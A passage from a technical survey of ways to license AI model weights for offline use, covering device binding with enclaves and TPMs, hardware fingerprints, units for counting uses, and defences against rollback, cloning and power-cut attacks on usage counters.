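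A server with eight GPUs contains at least nine chips that could count as the device. If the licence names all of them, the model stops whenever one GPU fails. If it names only the main processor, the hospital can replace GPUs freely but can't run the model on a second server, because the broker releases the key only to the program on the named processor. Naming only the main processor seems better for most licences, provided the program accepts only genuine GPUs in confidential mode.

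The program also has to check that the GPUs are in the same server as the main processor. The hospital might otherwise combine valid attestations from one server's processor and another's GPUs, a proxy attack of the kind that Rezabek and colleagues study. On recent AMD processors, Trusted I/O addresses this for devices that support it. As Asad and colleagues explain, the device identifies itself to the protected virtual machine over a protected link, and the virtual machine checks its identity and firmware. The device can then read and write the virtual machine's private memory directly. The broker can check in the attestation report that Trusted I/O is on and leave the approved program to check each GPU. A model spread over several servers needs the same checks on every server, and the licence has to list each main processor.

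### Encrypted weights that end up in ordinary memory

Some schemes bind a model's files to a device but decrypt the weights where an administrator can read them. In *On-Device DNN Model Binding with TPM-Backed Selective Layer Encryption* (December 2025), Bang and Lee encrypt only the layers that matter most to the task, usually the final classifier and a block near it. The device's TPM holds the key and does not export it. When the model loads, the software uses the TPM to decrypt each protected layer into a temporary buffer, copies the layer into the model and wipes the buffer. The model then runs as usual on the ordinary processor.

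Bang and Lee tested the method on a Raspberry Pi 4, using the image model ResNet-18 and a TPM implemented in software inside TrustZone. With two protected layers, the first load and run took 127 milliseconds instead of 100, and later runs still took 100. Copied files did not work on other devices, because the other devices lacked the key.

The decrypted layers still end up in ordinary memory. Bang and Lee assume an attacker with full control of the operating system and acknowledge that this attacker can see the decrypted weights there. They describe the exposure as brief, but the later runs took no extra time, which suggests that the decrypted layers stay in memory for as long as the model is loaded. An administrator could copy them once and combine them with the other layers, which were never encrypted. The method stops someone who has stolen the files but not a licensed recipient who is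 willing to dump the server's memory.

*Separating Intelligence from Inference* proposes a scheme closer to attested key release. The device produces an attestation, a licensing server checks it against the manufacturer's certificates, and the server returns a token containing the weights key, encrypted for that device. The token also contains a hardware identifier, so the scheme is meant to provide chip binding. The paper describes this use of enclaves as novel to its authors' knowledge, but Offline Model Guard used an enclave to license a model in 2020. The Offline Model Guard paper cites a still earlier system, MLCapsule, which ran models in Intel enclaves on users' machines.

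Under the proposal, the inference engine loads the decrypted weights without saving them to disk, but it doesn't have to run inside an enclave. Personal computers need only a TPM or Apple's Secure Enclave, which is a separate security processor, and the smaller office workstations use consumer graphics cards and a TPM. On these machines, an administrator could copy the decrypted weights from ordinary memory or the graphics card.

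### Fingerprints in the weights and in the chip

DeepAttest, a system that Chen, Fu and colleagues, in *Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Systems via Hardware/Software Co-design*, describe, also links models to devices, but it protects the maker of the device. The maker wants its hardware to run only models that it has approved. It gives each device a secret fingerprint f and retrains the approved model slightly, so that its weights carry that fingerprint. The retraining minimises

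L = L₀ + λ · MSE(f − Xw)

where L₀ is the model's usual training error, w holds averaged weights from the chosen layer, X is a secret matrix, MSE is the mean squared error and λ sets how strongly the fingerprint counts. When someone starts a model, an enclave on the device extracts the fingerprint from the weights and compares it with the stored one. If they differ, the device stops the model.

DeepAttest's check added 0.7% to the running time of the image model VGG16 and 1.9% to that of MobileNet, another image model, whereas running whole models inside the enclave took on average about 12 times as long as running them unprotected. The marked models were about as accurate as the originals. But DeepAttest neither encrypts the weights nor keeps them in the enclave, so someone who copies them to a computer without the check can run them normally. It therefore does not bind a model in the sense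 that a licensor needs.

Other methods use differences between chips as keys, without an enclave. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues, 2024) calls the stronger version hard locking. The owner measures a property of the licensed hardware, turns it into a key and encrypts the weights with it. Each time the model loads, the software measures the hardware again and decrypts the weights if the measurement matches.

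They propose three such properties. A clock fingerprint counts how many cycles a GPU takes to add numbers repeatedly. Two NVIDIA cards built on the same chip design gave the same count, so it identifies a family of devices. A numerical fingerprint hashes the small rounding errors from a series of calculations. It was the same on different GPUs of the same type but changed with the software version, so a routine update could lock out a paying customer. The third property is the pattern some memory cells settle into when the chip powers on, which can identify a single chip. The model's owner could also combine patterns from several chips to lock the model to that group.

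With the right fingerprint, a ResNet-18 image classifier kept its accuracy of 95.4%. With a wrong one it scored 10%, the same as random guessing among ten classes. Clifford and colleagues found that trying every fingerprint of b bits on this small model takes 0.3 × 2ᵇ seconds of processor time. A clock fingerprint has at most 20 bits, so trying them all would take under four days. They also transformed the weights before encryption so that a wrong guess produces plausible-looking numbers, so the attacker has to run the model to test each guess. This raised the time to about 16 days, and larger models would take longer. The memory pattern provides more than 256 bits, too many to guess.

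A licensed recipient has the hardware, so it can measure the fingerprint instead of guessing it. The software also decrypts the weights into ordinary memory when it loads them. Clifford and colleagues consider only attackers without physical access to the authorised hardware, and they state that none of their methods is secure by itself. Hard locking can make a stolen file useless to an outsider, but the hospital could unlock the model and copy it.

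Their weaker version, soft locking, makes a model perform badly when someone adapts it to other hardware. Engineers often set many of a model's weights to zero, or store them less precisely, so that it runs faster on a particular chip. A soft-locked ResNet-18 scored 93% unmodified and about 10% with a quarter of its weights set to zero. In tests on a harder set of images, retraining did not fully restore a model locked in this way. When the lock targeted models with half their weights removed, about five rounds of retraining recovered most of the accuracy, and in some set-ups adding random noise to the weights recovered much of it. An attacker can also have software imitate the intended hardware. This roughly doubled the running time of a language model with 2.7 billion weights, but for a recipient with a spare GPU it may cost less than a second licence.

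## What counts as a use, and how an enclave counts it

### Why software alone cannot limit uses

Suppose the owner sends the hospital an ordinary program that stops after 500 scans. Before the first scan, a technician copies the program onto ten disks. Each copy allows 500 scans, because it has no record of the scans run on the others. Hiding or encrypting the count doesn't help, because the technician can copy the whole program without finding the count. A use limit therefore needs either hardware that keeps a record of earlier runs or an outside party that must approve each run.

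Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum made this argument in *One-Time Programs* (2008), which introduced programs that run on one input of the user's choice and then stop working. A k-time program stops after k inputs. Under their definition, someone who holds a one-time program for a function f can learn no more about f than a single pair (x, f(x)) reveals. One application they suggest, a preview version of a program, is much like an offline model with a use limit. A customer can run the preview a few times without a network connection or a trusted clock, and without the vendor seeing what they do.

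The construction relies on a device called a one-time memory, which stores two secret keys and a tamper-proof bit that starts at 0. When the user asks for one of the keys, the device checks that the bit is 0, sets it to 1 and outputs that key. After that it returns only an error. To make a one-time program, the vendor converts the original into a circuit of logic gates and encrypts it gate by gate, a technique known as garbling. Each input bit has its own one-time memory, which holds one key for 0 and one for 1. The user can get only one key from each memory, and those keys let them compute the output for only one input.

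This would be impractical for a large AI model because each run uses up a new garbled circuit, which is at least as large as the computation it performs. A scan of a million pixels at 8 bits each would also need eight million one-time memories.

Goldwasser and colleagues considered a more compact alternative, a shielded processor that decrypts and runs the program internally and uses a counter to limit runs. They rejected it because such a processor is complex, expensive and vulnerable to side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from physical signs such as power use. If its decryption key leaks, all protection is lost. Enclaves closely resemble this design, and an owner who relies on one accepts the same weaknesses.

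Zhao, Choi and colleagues built a version of one-time programs from ordinary parts costing less than $500 in *One-Time Programs made Practical* (2019), although a 2022 blog post, *One-Time Programs*, suggests that nobody uses them because the hardware they require does not exist. The 2019 version used Intel TXT, which suspends everything else on a computer and runs one measured program, and a TPM, whose internal storage held a flag that only this program could reach. Copying the hard drive did not reset the flag. In their example, a company ships a computer that performs one private genetic test, which takes the customer 34 seconds. The program changes the flag before it starts the test, so the customer can lose the only run to a crash halfway through.

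Other researchers have tried to do without special memory devices. *One Time Programs with Limited Memory* (Durnoga, Dziembowski and colleagues, 2015) assumes instead that the device has limited memory and can leak only a limited amount of data, so the user still has a physical device whose contents they cannot fully copy. *Quantum one-time programs* (Broadbent, Gutoski and Stebila, 2012) explores storing the program in a quantum state that cannot be copied. *Query-Limited RAM Programs and their Applications* (Liu, Raizes and colleagues, 2026) extends this to programs that keep a memory between runs, and its motivating example is access to a powerful AI model. The quantum state grows only slightly as the number of permitted steps rises. But the security proof relies on an idealised hidden function that everyone can query, and the user needs a quantum computer, so the hospital's owner still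 needs an enclave or an online check.

### Calls, inputs, tokens and computation

A licence for 1,000 uses can allow very different amounts of work, depending on what counts as a use. Suppose the hospital's model reads a scan of 800 tokens and writes a report of 200. The graphics processor takes half a second to process one scan alone, but it can process a batch of 500 in 100 seconds rather than 250 because it works on many at once. The hospital sends 500 scans in one call.

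| One use is | Uses in the batch | Uses left | Scans the whole licence allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 1 | 999 | 500,000, in batches of 500 |
| One input | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| One token | 500,000 | Not enough for the batch | 1 |
| One second of GPU time | 100 | 900 | 5,000 in batches of 500, or 2,000 singly |

Calls are the easiest unit to count and the easiest to exploit, because one call can process a whole batch of inputs. If the licence limits the number of calls, the owner also has to cap the batch size, or the hospital could send 500 inputs per call and get 500 times the use the owner meant to sell.

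Counting inputs fixes this as long as the program can tell where one input ends and the next begins. But the hospital might paste four small scans into one image, and a user of a language model can put ten questions into one prompt. Counting inputs therefore suits models that accept data of a fixed size and form.

Token counts track the work more closely, and Cirrascale already offers to bill by the token. But the length of an answer isn't known until it has been written. The program can reserve the maximum number of tokens at the start and return the unused ones, or it can count as it goes and risk stopping in the middle of an answer.

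GPU time reflects the cost of running the model, but it changes with the batch size and the hardware, and the program needs a clock that the hospital cannot slow down. Counting arithmetic operations doesn't require a clock, because the program can calculate the number from the model's structure and the length of the input and output.

The best unit also depends on why the owner wants a limit. Counting tokens or operations makes sense if the owner wants to recover costs. If the owner mainly fears extraction, in which the recipient trains a substitute model on the original's answers, the number of different answers that leave the enclave matters more.

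The owner must also decide whether a repeated input counts as a new use. Liu and colleagues distinguish physical queries, which count every run, from effective queries, which count the distinct inputs whose answers the user has learned. They need the distinction because a quantum user can run a program partway and then undo the run, but it is also useful for an ordinary licence. If a printer fails and a hospital runs the same scan again, it learns nothing new if the model always gives the same report for the same scan, so the owner could choose not to count the repeat. The enclave would then have to store a hash of every earlier input. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a repeated prompt can produce a new answer, and if repeats weren't counted, the user would get that answer without using up any of the limit.

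The limit need not be fixed in advance either. Liu and colleagues also describe pay-per-use programs, which add up the cost of each step and let the user prove the total later. An enclave could similarly sign its running total at the end of each month so that the owner could bill the user.

### MLCapsule's counter

*MLCapsule* (Hanzlik, Salem and colleagues, 2018) describes an enclave that counts inputs. The aim was to give a provider the same control over a model on a customer's machine as over an online service, including the ability to charge per query. The paper gives the example of Google's image-recognition service, which charged $1.50 per 1,000 queries.

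In the setup phase, the user downloads the enclave's program from the provider, along with an ordinary application that starts it. The exchange that follows resembles attested key release, except that the provider encrypts the weights themselves with the enclave's public key instead of sending a separate weights key. The enclave then seals the weights, and the application stores the sealed file on disk. After that, the user doesn't need to contact the provider again. Hanzlik and colleagues treat the model's architecture as public, so only the weights are secret.

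In the inference phase, the application restarts the enclave and gives it the sealed weights and the user's input. The SGX processors of the time had only about 90 megabytes for an enclave's program and data, so the application can supply the weights one layer at a time. The enclave unseals each layer and computes with it, then returns the classification after the last layer.

The provider sets a threshold N during setup, and the enclave stores a count c that starts at zero. Before each classification, the enclave compares c with N and returns an error if the customer has used up the allowance. Otherwise it classifies the input and adds one to c, so a batch of 500 images counts as 500 uses. The customer has to buy queries in blocks rather than one at a time, though Hanzlik and colleagues note that Google sold its queries in blocks too.

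A customer might try to reset the count by creating a fresh enclave. In the version of *MLCapsule* published in 2021, Hanzlik, Zhang and colleagues reply that the provider sends the weights to each customer only once, so a fresh enclave would have no model to run. The customer can still give the enclave an old sealed file with a lower count. Hanzlik and colleagues acknowledge this rollback problem and cite other researchers' hardware counters and distributed schemes as remedies.

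A recipient can also get an uncounted use if the enclave releases the answer before saving the new count. In the 2021 design, the enclave returns the classification and then stores the model and the new count. If a hospital cuts the power between these steps, it gets the answer, but the disk still holds the old count. Zhao and colleagues' one-time program avoids this by recording the use first, but it may count a run that never finishes. A safer order is to seal the answer together with the new count before releasing it. If the power fails, the program can then release the stored answer after the restart without counting another use.

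The same check before each answer can cover the query itself as well as the count. Hanzlik and colleagues added a small classifier that recognises queries designed to reveal a model's architecture. In a test, it caught all 500 malicious images and blocked none of 500 ordinary ones, although they warn that attackers could make such queries harder to spot. They also ran a defence against extraction that compares each new query with a stored set of earlier ones. That set needs the same protection as the count, because a customer who restores an old copy erases the record of later queries.

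### What the MLCapsule theorem proves

The 2018 version includes a proof of a property called ML model secrecy. Its definition compares two situations. In one, the recipient gets the real encrypted model and runs it in the enclave. In the other, the recipient gets a fake file made without the weights, and a program called a simulator answers the queries by consulting the model, as an online service would. The system has ML model secrecy if there is a simulator for which no efficient recipient can reliably tell the two apart:

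|Pr[D = 1 in the real case] − Pr[D = 1 in the simulated case]| ≤ negl(λ)

Here D is the recipient's guess, λ is the security parameter, which sets the strength of the cryptography, and negl(λ) is a quantity that shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/λ. If the recipient cannot tell the difference, it learns nothing from the encrypted model that it would not learn from an online service.

The proof assumes that the encryption is secure and that nobody can forge an attestation. It starts with the real system and turns it into the simulated one in small steps:

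1. Exclude any recipient who makes a valid request for the weights without running the genuine program. Such a recipient would have forged an attestation.
2. Answer queries directly from the model instead of through the enclave. The answers are the same, so the recipient sees no change.
3. Replace the encrypted weights with an encryption of zero. A recipient who noticed would have broken the encryption.

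The recipient now holds a file with no weights in it and gets its answers from the simulator, which is the simulated case.

The theorem does not cover the use limit. The simulator answers every query, so a recipient who makes a million queries under a licence for 1,000 does not violate ML model secrecy. The enclave program in the proof has no counter. Hanzlik and colleagues also define a correct system as one that gives the model's answer to every input, so a system that returns an error on the 1,001st input would not be correct. They argue separately, without proof, that the threshold enforces payment. The 2021 version leaves out the theorem's proof but concludes that the design "provably" gives the provider as much control as an online service. An online service can enforce a limit, so this claim goes further than the 2018 theorem.

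Goldwasser and colleagues' definition includes the use limit. Their simulator can query the function exactly once. If a user obtains two answers, no simulator can reproduce what the user knows, so the program fails the definition. A licence for N uses would need a simulator with N queries.

Even a proof of that kind would depend on how it modelled the hardware. The MLCapsule proof uses idealised hardware that keeps each enclave's state inside itself, where the recipient cannot replace it, so a counter added to this model could never go backwards. On a real SGX machine, the sealed count is on the recipient's disk, so the result would not hold without protection against rollback.

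### Permission for each input

Hanzlik and colleagues describe an alternative to the counter, in which the owner keeps the count on its own server and approves each input. The hospital computes a hash of a scan and sends only the hash to the owner. The owner signs it, deducts one use and returns the signature. The enclave hashes the scan again and processes it only if the signature matches that hash. The hospital cannot reuse a signature for a different scan, because it has no practical way to find two scans with the same hash.

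Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024), in *OML*, a paper they revised in 2025, build a general framework around the same exchange. They call the permission a token, in a different sense from the word fragments a model reads:

pₓ = σ(h(x), k_own)

Here x is the input, h(x) is its hash or a similar fingerprint, k_own is the owner's secret key, and σ is the procedure that produces the permission pₓ, such as a digital signature. The model should work normally when it receives x with pₓ and give a useless answer or an error otherwise.

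Asking an outside party is not enough if the recipient can edit the program. Cheng and colleagues show this with a wrapper that checks the signature and then runs the model. A recipient who can read the code can delete the check and still run the model. Their enclave version prevents this by decrypting the weights only inside the enclave, after the check has succeeded. They thought enclaves were unsuitable for models with billions of parameters because GPUs with confidential computing were not yet commercially available. Products such as Cirrascale's have since removed that obstacle.

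The framework also covers models outside enclaves, with weaker or slower protection. Obfuscation scrambles the code to make the check harder to find, but a determined attacker will eventually find and remove the check. Homomorphic encryption lets the owner refuse to decrypt an answer, but Cheng and colleagues estimate that it makes the model 1,000 to 100,000 times slower. Their own working system, OML 1.0, trains secret question-and-answer pairs into the model to detect violations afterwards. If a company fails to report a fraction α of its queries, the probability that it goes undetected after n independent test questions is (1 − α)ⁿ. With 10% unreported and 50 questions, that is about 0.5%. The method requires someone outside the company to be able to question the model, so it suits a public chatbot but can't be used on a server inside a hospital.

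| | Counter in the enclave | Permission for each input |
|---|---|---|
| Connection to the owner | At setup and when buying more uses | For every new input |
| What the owner learns | Nothing about individual uses | The time of each request, and a hash |
| Buying more | In blocks | One use at a time |
| Restoring an old disk | Can reset the count | Does not restore permissions already spent |

Requiring permission for each input largely removes the rollback problem, because the hospital cannot alter the count. But the hospital cannot process scans when the connection fails, and it cannot get permissions in advance because each one depends on the hash of a particular scan. The owner could instead sell vouchers that work for any input, but the enclave would then have to keep a record of the vouchers it had accepted, and restoring an earlier copy of the disk could erase entries from that record.

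Permissions also limit the number of distinct inputs, not the number of runs. Once the owner has signed h(x), the enclave will accept x repeatedly unless it keeps a record of earlier requests. This doesn't matter for a model that always gives the same output for the same input. With a language model, the recipient could use one permission to collect many different answers to the same prompt. The program can prevent this by deriving its random choices from the input, so that the same prompt always gives the same answer.

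The owner can't tell a batch from a single scan, because the owner sees only a hash, which has the same length whether it covers one scan or 500. The approved program therefore has to reject anything but a single scan. For a licence that counts tokens, the owner could sign a maximum length along with the hash, and the program would enforce it.

How much a hash protects the hospital's privacy depends on the input. Nobody can reconstruct a chest scan from its hash, but if the input is a short form with a few thousand possible answers, the owner can hash every possibility and see which one matches. Cheng and colleagues' framework allows a cryptographic commitment in place of a plain hash, and a commitment can mix a random value into the input to prevent this guessing. The owner would still see how many scans the hospital reads and when, whereas a local counter would keep that information private.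 The owner also cannot refuse a request because of its content, since it sees only the hash or commitment.

### DeepContract

DeepContract, which Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues presented at the security conference ACSAC in 2023, combines local use with regular contact. They were responding to methods that make a model work only for authorised users but give the owner no control after authorisation. DeepContract is meant to let owners grant and withdraw the right to use a model at any time.

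The owner and the user first agree on a contract that sets the authorisation period, the interval between checks and a security level. The owner's software turns these terms into code for an SGX enclave, so a user who changed the period from one month to twelve would change the enclave's measurement. While the model runs, the enclave loads the encrypted weights it needs, checks and decrypts them, and uploads its usage status to the owner. If the user breaks the contract, the authorisation ends.

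The system scrambles each layer's weights with the baker map, a rule that rearranges the entries of a grid, and reverses the scrambling inside the enclave. This decryption was 2.4 times as fast as in one earlier scheme and 8.9 times as fast as in another. Attackers with 25% to 30% of the training data could not retrain the scrambled models to useful accuracy. This is evidence that the scrambling resists one kind of attack, but it gives weaker assurance than a standard cipher such as AES would. Running a model was 23% slower than with Occlumency, a system that runs models inside an enclave without keeping their weights secret, and 8% to 13% slower at more relaxed security levels.

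The contract terms that Zhuang and colleagues list do not include a number of uses. An owner could still enforce a limit by comparing the uploaded usage with what the customer has paid for. But the hospital controls the network and can block the uploads, so the program has to stop when a check fails. Withdrawal "at any time" then means at the next check. If checks are a day apart and the server can read 2,000 scans a day, a hospital that blocks the uploads and resets the local count could get up to 2,000 unpaid readings before the program stops. Hourly checks would cut this to about 83, but the hospital could then read scans for at most an hour after losing its connection.

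## Stopping the counter from being reset or copied

A use limit that works offline depends on a counter stored on the recipient's disk. The enclave can encrypt the counter, but the recipient can still restore an old copy of it or run several copies of the enclave at once.

### Why a sealed count can be out of date

When the hospital's program seals its count, it encrypts the number and adds an authentication tag, a short code computed from the sealing key and the file's contents. If a technician changes a single bit, the tag no longer matches and the program rejects the file. But the tag on a file sealed on 1 March is still valid on 20 March, because neither the key nor the contents have changed. *MammothDP* (Kirschte, Peinemann and colleagues, 2026) notes that sealing in current commercial enclaves provides secrecy and authenticity but not freshness, the assurance that the file is the latest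 one.

A date or serial number in the file doesn't help by itself, because after a restart the program has nothing to compare it with. Keeping a hash of the latest file in the program's protected memory doesn't solve this, because the program loses that memory whenever it stops, and whoever runs the machine can stop it at any time (Brandenburger, Lorenz and colleagues, 2017, *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory*).

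### Restoring an old count

Suppose the hospital has a licence for 1,000 scans. A technician copies the disk before the first scan and restores the copy whenever the allowance is nearly used up.

| Step | Count on the disk | Scans actually read |
|---|---|---|
| Technician copies the disk | 0 | 0 |
| Hospital reads 999 scans | 999 | 999 |
| Technician restores the copy | 0 | 999 |
| Hospital reads 999 more | 999 | 1,998 |
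| Technician restores the copy again | 0 | 1,998 |

This is a rollback attack. With r restorations, the hospital can read 999 × (r + 1) scans without the count ever reaching the limit, so 100 restorations allow 100,899 scans. The technician doesn't have to decrypt or alter anything.

*Trust Management as a Service* (Gregor, Ozga and colleagues, 2020) describes a company that supplied a machine-learning program to a customer, who used it to train models on offline computers. The company wanted to limit how many models the customer could produce, but the customer could get round the limit by returning the program to an earlier state. This was one of the cases that guided the design of PALÆMON, the system the paper presents. On Intel's developer forum, a user named Chao raised the same problem for confidential documents that a reader may open only a set number of times.

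### Running several copies

In a cloning attack, the technician uses the current sealed state instead of an old file. They copy it ten times and start ten copies of the program on the licensed server. All ten can open the file, and each counts separately from zero, so together they read 10,000 scans.

Brandenburger and colleagues call this a forking attack. It works even on hardware that runs only one enclave at a time, because the operator can switch between copies and give each one its own saved state. A defence that only checks at start-up whether the file is current will not detect cloning, since all ten files are current when the ten copies start.

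### The monotonic counter

The usual remedy is a monotonic counter, a number that the hardware can raise but never lower and that survives a loss of power. Each time the program saves its state, it raises the counter and writes the new value into the sealed file. Let c be the value in the hardware, v the value in the file, u the number of scans read and N the limit.

1. At set-up, the program creates a counter. It seals a file containing the weights key, the counter's identifier, N = 1,000, u = 0 and v = c.
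2. At every start, the program opens the file and reads the hardware counter. If v = c, the file is the latest one. If v is lower, the program stops.
3. Before each scan, the program checks that u is below N. It raises the hardware counter by one and checks that the result is v + 1.
4. It seals a new file with u + 1 and v + 1.
5. It runs the model and releases the report.

Suppose the counter is at 40 at set-up. After 999 scans, both the counter and the latest file are at 1,039. If the technician then restores the first file, which contains 40, the program stops at step 2.

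Cloned copies get past step 2 because the count is 40 in every file and in the hardware. The first copy to read a scan raises the hardware counter to 41 and continues. The second copy then raises it to 42, but it needs 41 to continue, so it stops at step 3.

The hospital could also try to fake the counter by intercepting the program's request and returning the value stored in the old file. The program therefore needs an authenticated connection to the counter. Kirschte and colleagues use a TPM, which signs its replies together with a fresh nonce.

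Alternatively, the hospital could delete the sealed file and pretend this is a new installation. The program would then have no weights key, and the key broker must refuse to send a second one. A broker that checks only the chip identifier would accept the request, because it comes from the licensed machine, so the broker must also record that it has already issued this licence.

### Count-limited objects

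*Virtual Monotonic Counters and Count-Limited Objects using a TPM* (Sarmenta, van Dijk and colleagues, 2006) proposes a way to enforce a limit without saving a new file after each use. A count-limited object is an encrypted key or file that a TPM will use only while a particular counter is within a set range. The owner checks that the hospital's TPM is genuine and gets the identifier of a new counter on it. The owner then encrypts a key for that TPM together with a condition, such as "raise this counter before each use, and stop after 1,000". The TPM enforces the condition each time the hospital asks it to use the key.

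The encrypted object never changes, so restoring an old copy of the disk doesn't reset the counter. Copying the object doesn't allow extra uses, because all copies share the same counter.

The paper describes several variants. An owner could put 20 encrypted files on a customer's machine and let the customer open any three. An object could also move between machines. To give another TPM k uses, the first TPM has to raise its own counter by k, so the transfer never increases the total number of uses.

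Limiting a decryption key to 1,000 uses would do little by itself to restrict use of an AI model, because the TPM would release the weights into ordinary memory and the hospital would need to decrypt them only once. Limiting a signing key to 1,000 uses would work better, because the enclave could be set to read only scans whose hashes the TPM had signed. This would be an offline version of the per-input permission described earlier.

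The TPM 1.2 standard required only four counters, and after software raised one, the others stayed locked until the machine restarted. Sarmenta and colleagues suggested storing a single hash in the TPM to protect a tree of about four billion virtual counters kept on the ordinary disk. They estimated that each operation would take 1.7 seconds. The proposal needed commands that TPMs of the time did not have. Their follow-up, *Offline Count-Limited Certificates*, works with hardware that was already common, but it detects overuse instead of preventing it.

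An enclave can use the same idea with any hardware counter it can reach. The sealed file would contain the weights key, the counter's identifier and the highest permitted value (1,040 in the example above). The program raises the counter before each scan and runs the model only if the result is 1,040 or less. This is simpler than the five-step procedure and seems preferable when every use counts as one. A licence that counts tokens would need thousands of increments for each long answer, so it still needs a saved count and a version check.

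### A power cut at the wrong moment

The program cannot raise the counter, save the file and release the report all at once, so the power can always fail between two of these steps.

If the program counts first, a power cut after step 3 leaves the hardware at 41 and the file at 40. An old file would produce the same mismatch, and Brandenburger and colleagues point out that the enclave cannot distinguish a crash from an attack. A strict program would refuse to start, and the hospital would lose the rest of its licence. A more lenient program could accept a file exactly one step behind and count the missing scan as used, so the hospital would lose one use per crash. This is safe for the owner, because a technician who restores the previous file gets the same count as before.

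The 2021 design of MLCapsule releases the answer before raising the count, so adding a hardware counter would not prevent the uncounted uses described earlier. If the hospital cuts the server's power after getting the answer but before the counter rises, the file and the hardware still match after the restart. The hospital loses only the time needed to restart the server and load the weights.

Counting each scan before it runs is better for a licence than counting it afterwards. With a few crashes a year, an honest hospital might lose a few scans, which the owner could refund under the contract. Counting afterwards would let a dishonest hospital run an unlimited number of scans.

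The counter also has to survive a power cut. Sarmenta and colleagues have the program read the counter after a failure to check whether the last increment took effect. This assumes that the hardware holds either the old value or the new one. The TPM 1.2 standard did not guarantee that, although extra hardware in the chip could make it very likely.

### Privacy budgets

Research on private statistics has produced a way to avoid losing a use. Differential privacy adds random noise to a result so that nobody can tell whether a particular person's record was in the data. Each result still reveals a little, so the system sets a privacy budget and stops when it is used up. As with a use limit, the machine's operator must not be able to restore the budget. An attacker who rolls it back can repeat the same query with fresh noise and average the results, which reduces the noise to a tenth after a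 hundred repeats.

Kirschte and colleagues trained decision trees on sensitive data under such a budget. Instead of a plain number, they store a hash that depends on every input so far:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ xₙ)

Here xₙ is the latest input and hₙ₋₁ the previous hash. They adapted this method from an earlier system called Memoir. Applied to the hospital, it would work as follows:

1. The program checks that the hash in its sealed state matches the one in the TPM.
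2. It seals the new scan, xₙ, and saves it on the disk.
3. It computes hₙ and writes it to the TPM.
4. It runs the model, then seals its new state together with hₙ.

If the power fails during step 4, the TPM contains hₙ but the saved state contains hₙ₋₁. The program opens the saved scan, computes H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ xₙ) and compares the result with the hash in the TPM. If they match, it runs that scan again. A different scan would produce a different hash, so the hospital cannot use the recovery to get an uncounted reading. With a plain counter, the program could detect that one use was unfinished but could not identify which scan it belonged to.

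The hospital loses nothing in the crash, and cutting the power on purpose only gets it the same report again. This works only if the model gives the same output each time, so the program has to fix any random choices in advance. Kirschte and colleagues do this with a random seed that the enclave stores in its sealed state.

Kirschte and colleagues also found a weakness in an earlier system, ElephantDP, which updates the counter after running the computation but before releasing the result. An attacker can let the computation run, record how long its steps take, kill the program before it saves anything, and repeat this with any input. The attacker never sees a result, but the timings can reveal secrets. A model owner has the same reason to update the counter before running the model. Recovery still allows repeated runs of the last input, so Kirschte and colleagues also rewrote the code to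 make its timing depend as little as possible on the data.

### Speed, wear and blocks of uses

Hardware counters are slow. Brandenburger and colleagues measured an average of 60 milliseconds per increment on early SGX and cite another group's figure of about 95 milliseconds. A program that increments the counter once per use can therefore handle at most about 16.7 uses a second at 60 milliseconds, or 10.5 at 95. When Brandenburger and colleagues added a simulated 60-millisecond counter to a small database, the database handled about 12 operations a second.

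This is tolerable for the hospital, because if the model takes half a second to read a scan, the counter adds 12% to 19% to that time. For a language model that counts every token, a limit of 10 to 17 tokens a second across all users would be far too low.

Wear may be a bigger problem. *ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) found that SGX's counter memory became unusable after about 1.05 million writes. At one increment every 250 milliseconds, it would wear out in about three days. At one increment per scan, a hospital that reads 2,000 scans a day would reach the limit in about 17 months.

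Reserving uses in blocks helps with both problems. The program raises the counter once, records that it has taken 100 uses, and counts them off in protected memory. The maximum rate rises to between 1,050 and 1,670 uses a second, and the counter memory lasts for 105 million uses. If the program shuts down normally, it can save the unused part of the block with a new counter value.

In a crash, the program loses its record of how many of the block's 100 uses are gone. If it counts the whole block as used, the hospital loses up to 100 uses, or about 50 on average if crashes come at random. Ten badly timed crashes could use up a licence for 1,000 scans but would hardly matter on a licence for a million. If the program instead restores the block, the hospital can make 99 uses, cut the power and start the block again. The owner should therefore count the whole block as used and choose a block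 size that is small compared with the licence.

*CRISP*, by Hartono, Brito and Fetzer (2024), also groups increments, but the program saves its data and continues without waiting for the counter. A separate process then raises the counter once for all recent changes. If each increment takes 20 milliseconds, an attacker has up to about 40 milliseconds to undo a change. In a test with constant disk writes and a simulated counter, each increment covered an average of 206 saved changes.

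For a use limit, this has the same flaw as releasing the report first, because the hospital can cut the power before the counter catches up. CRISP provides a call that makes the program wait until the counter has caught up. A program running a licensed model would have to make that call before releasing each report. In the disk test, waiting after 1% of the writes cut the speed to 31% of what it had been. The hospital's program writes so rarely that the delay would matter much less.

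### One increment per start

PALÆMON goes further and raises the hardware counter only when it starts. It is a service that runs in its own enclave and stores, for each program it protects, a hash of that program's latest files. Its database contains a version number v, which it compares with the hardware counter c:

1. At start-up, PALÆMON checks that v = c and exits if they differ.
2. It raises c by one and checks that c = v + 1.
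3. It accepts requests. During this time v stays one behind c.
4. At an orderly shutdown, it finishes its remaining work and raises v by one, so that the two match again.

This also ensures that only one instance runs. If v and c are both 7, the first copy raises c to 8. A second copy started later from the same files has v = 7, reads c = 8 and exits. If two copies start at the same time, both may pass the first check, but the second increment raises c to 9 and that copy exits. The second increment also prevents the other copy from restarting after it shuts down, because it will save v = 8 while c is 9.

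While PALÆMON runs, its updates don't use the hardware counter. Gregor and colleagues achieved 13 increments a second with SGX's own counter, and about 100,000 times as many with a counter in an ordinary file that PALÆMON protected.

The disadvantage is that PALÆMON treats every crash as an attack. After a power cut, v is still one behind c, so the service will not start. Gregor and colleagues assume well-maintained machines with backup power and a second instance to take over. A hospital with only one server would have no readings until the owner helped.

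The owner would then have to decide how many uses remain, with no reliable record of what happened since the last orderly shutdown. If it accepts the hospital's word, the hospital can again get uncounted uses by cutting the power. PALÆMON lets several parties share such decisions through a policy board, whose members approve changes and can have a veto, and a model owner could insist on a seat on that board.

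### Restoring a backup for good reasons

Hospitals also restore old disks because the current one has failed. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2025) argues that existing protections wrongly treat every restoration as an attack. The paper's system, REBOUND, allows a return to an earlier state if a policy permits it. REBOUND records who asked for the restoration and why, and saves the restored state as a new step with a new counter value, so the hardware counter never goes down.

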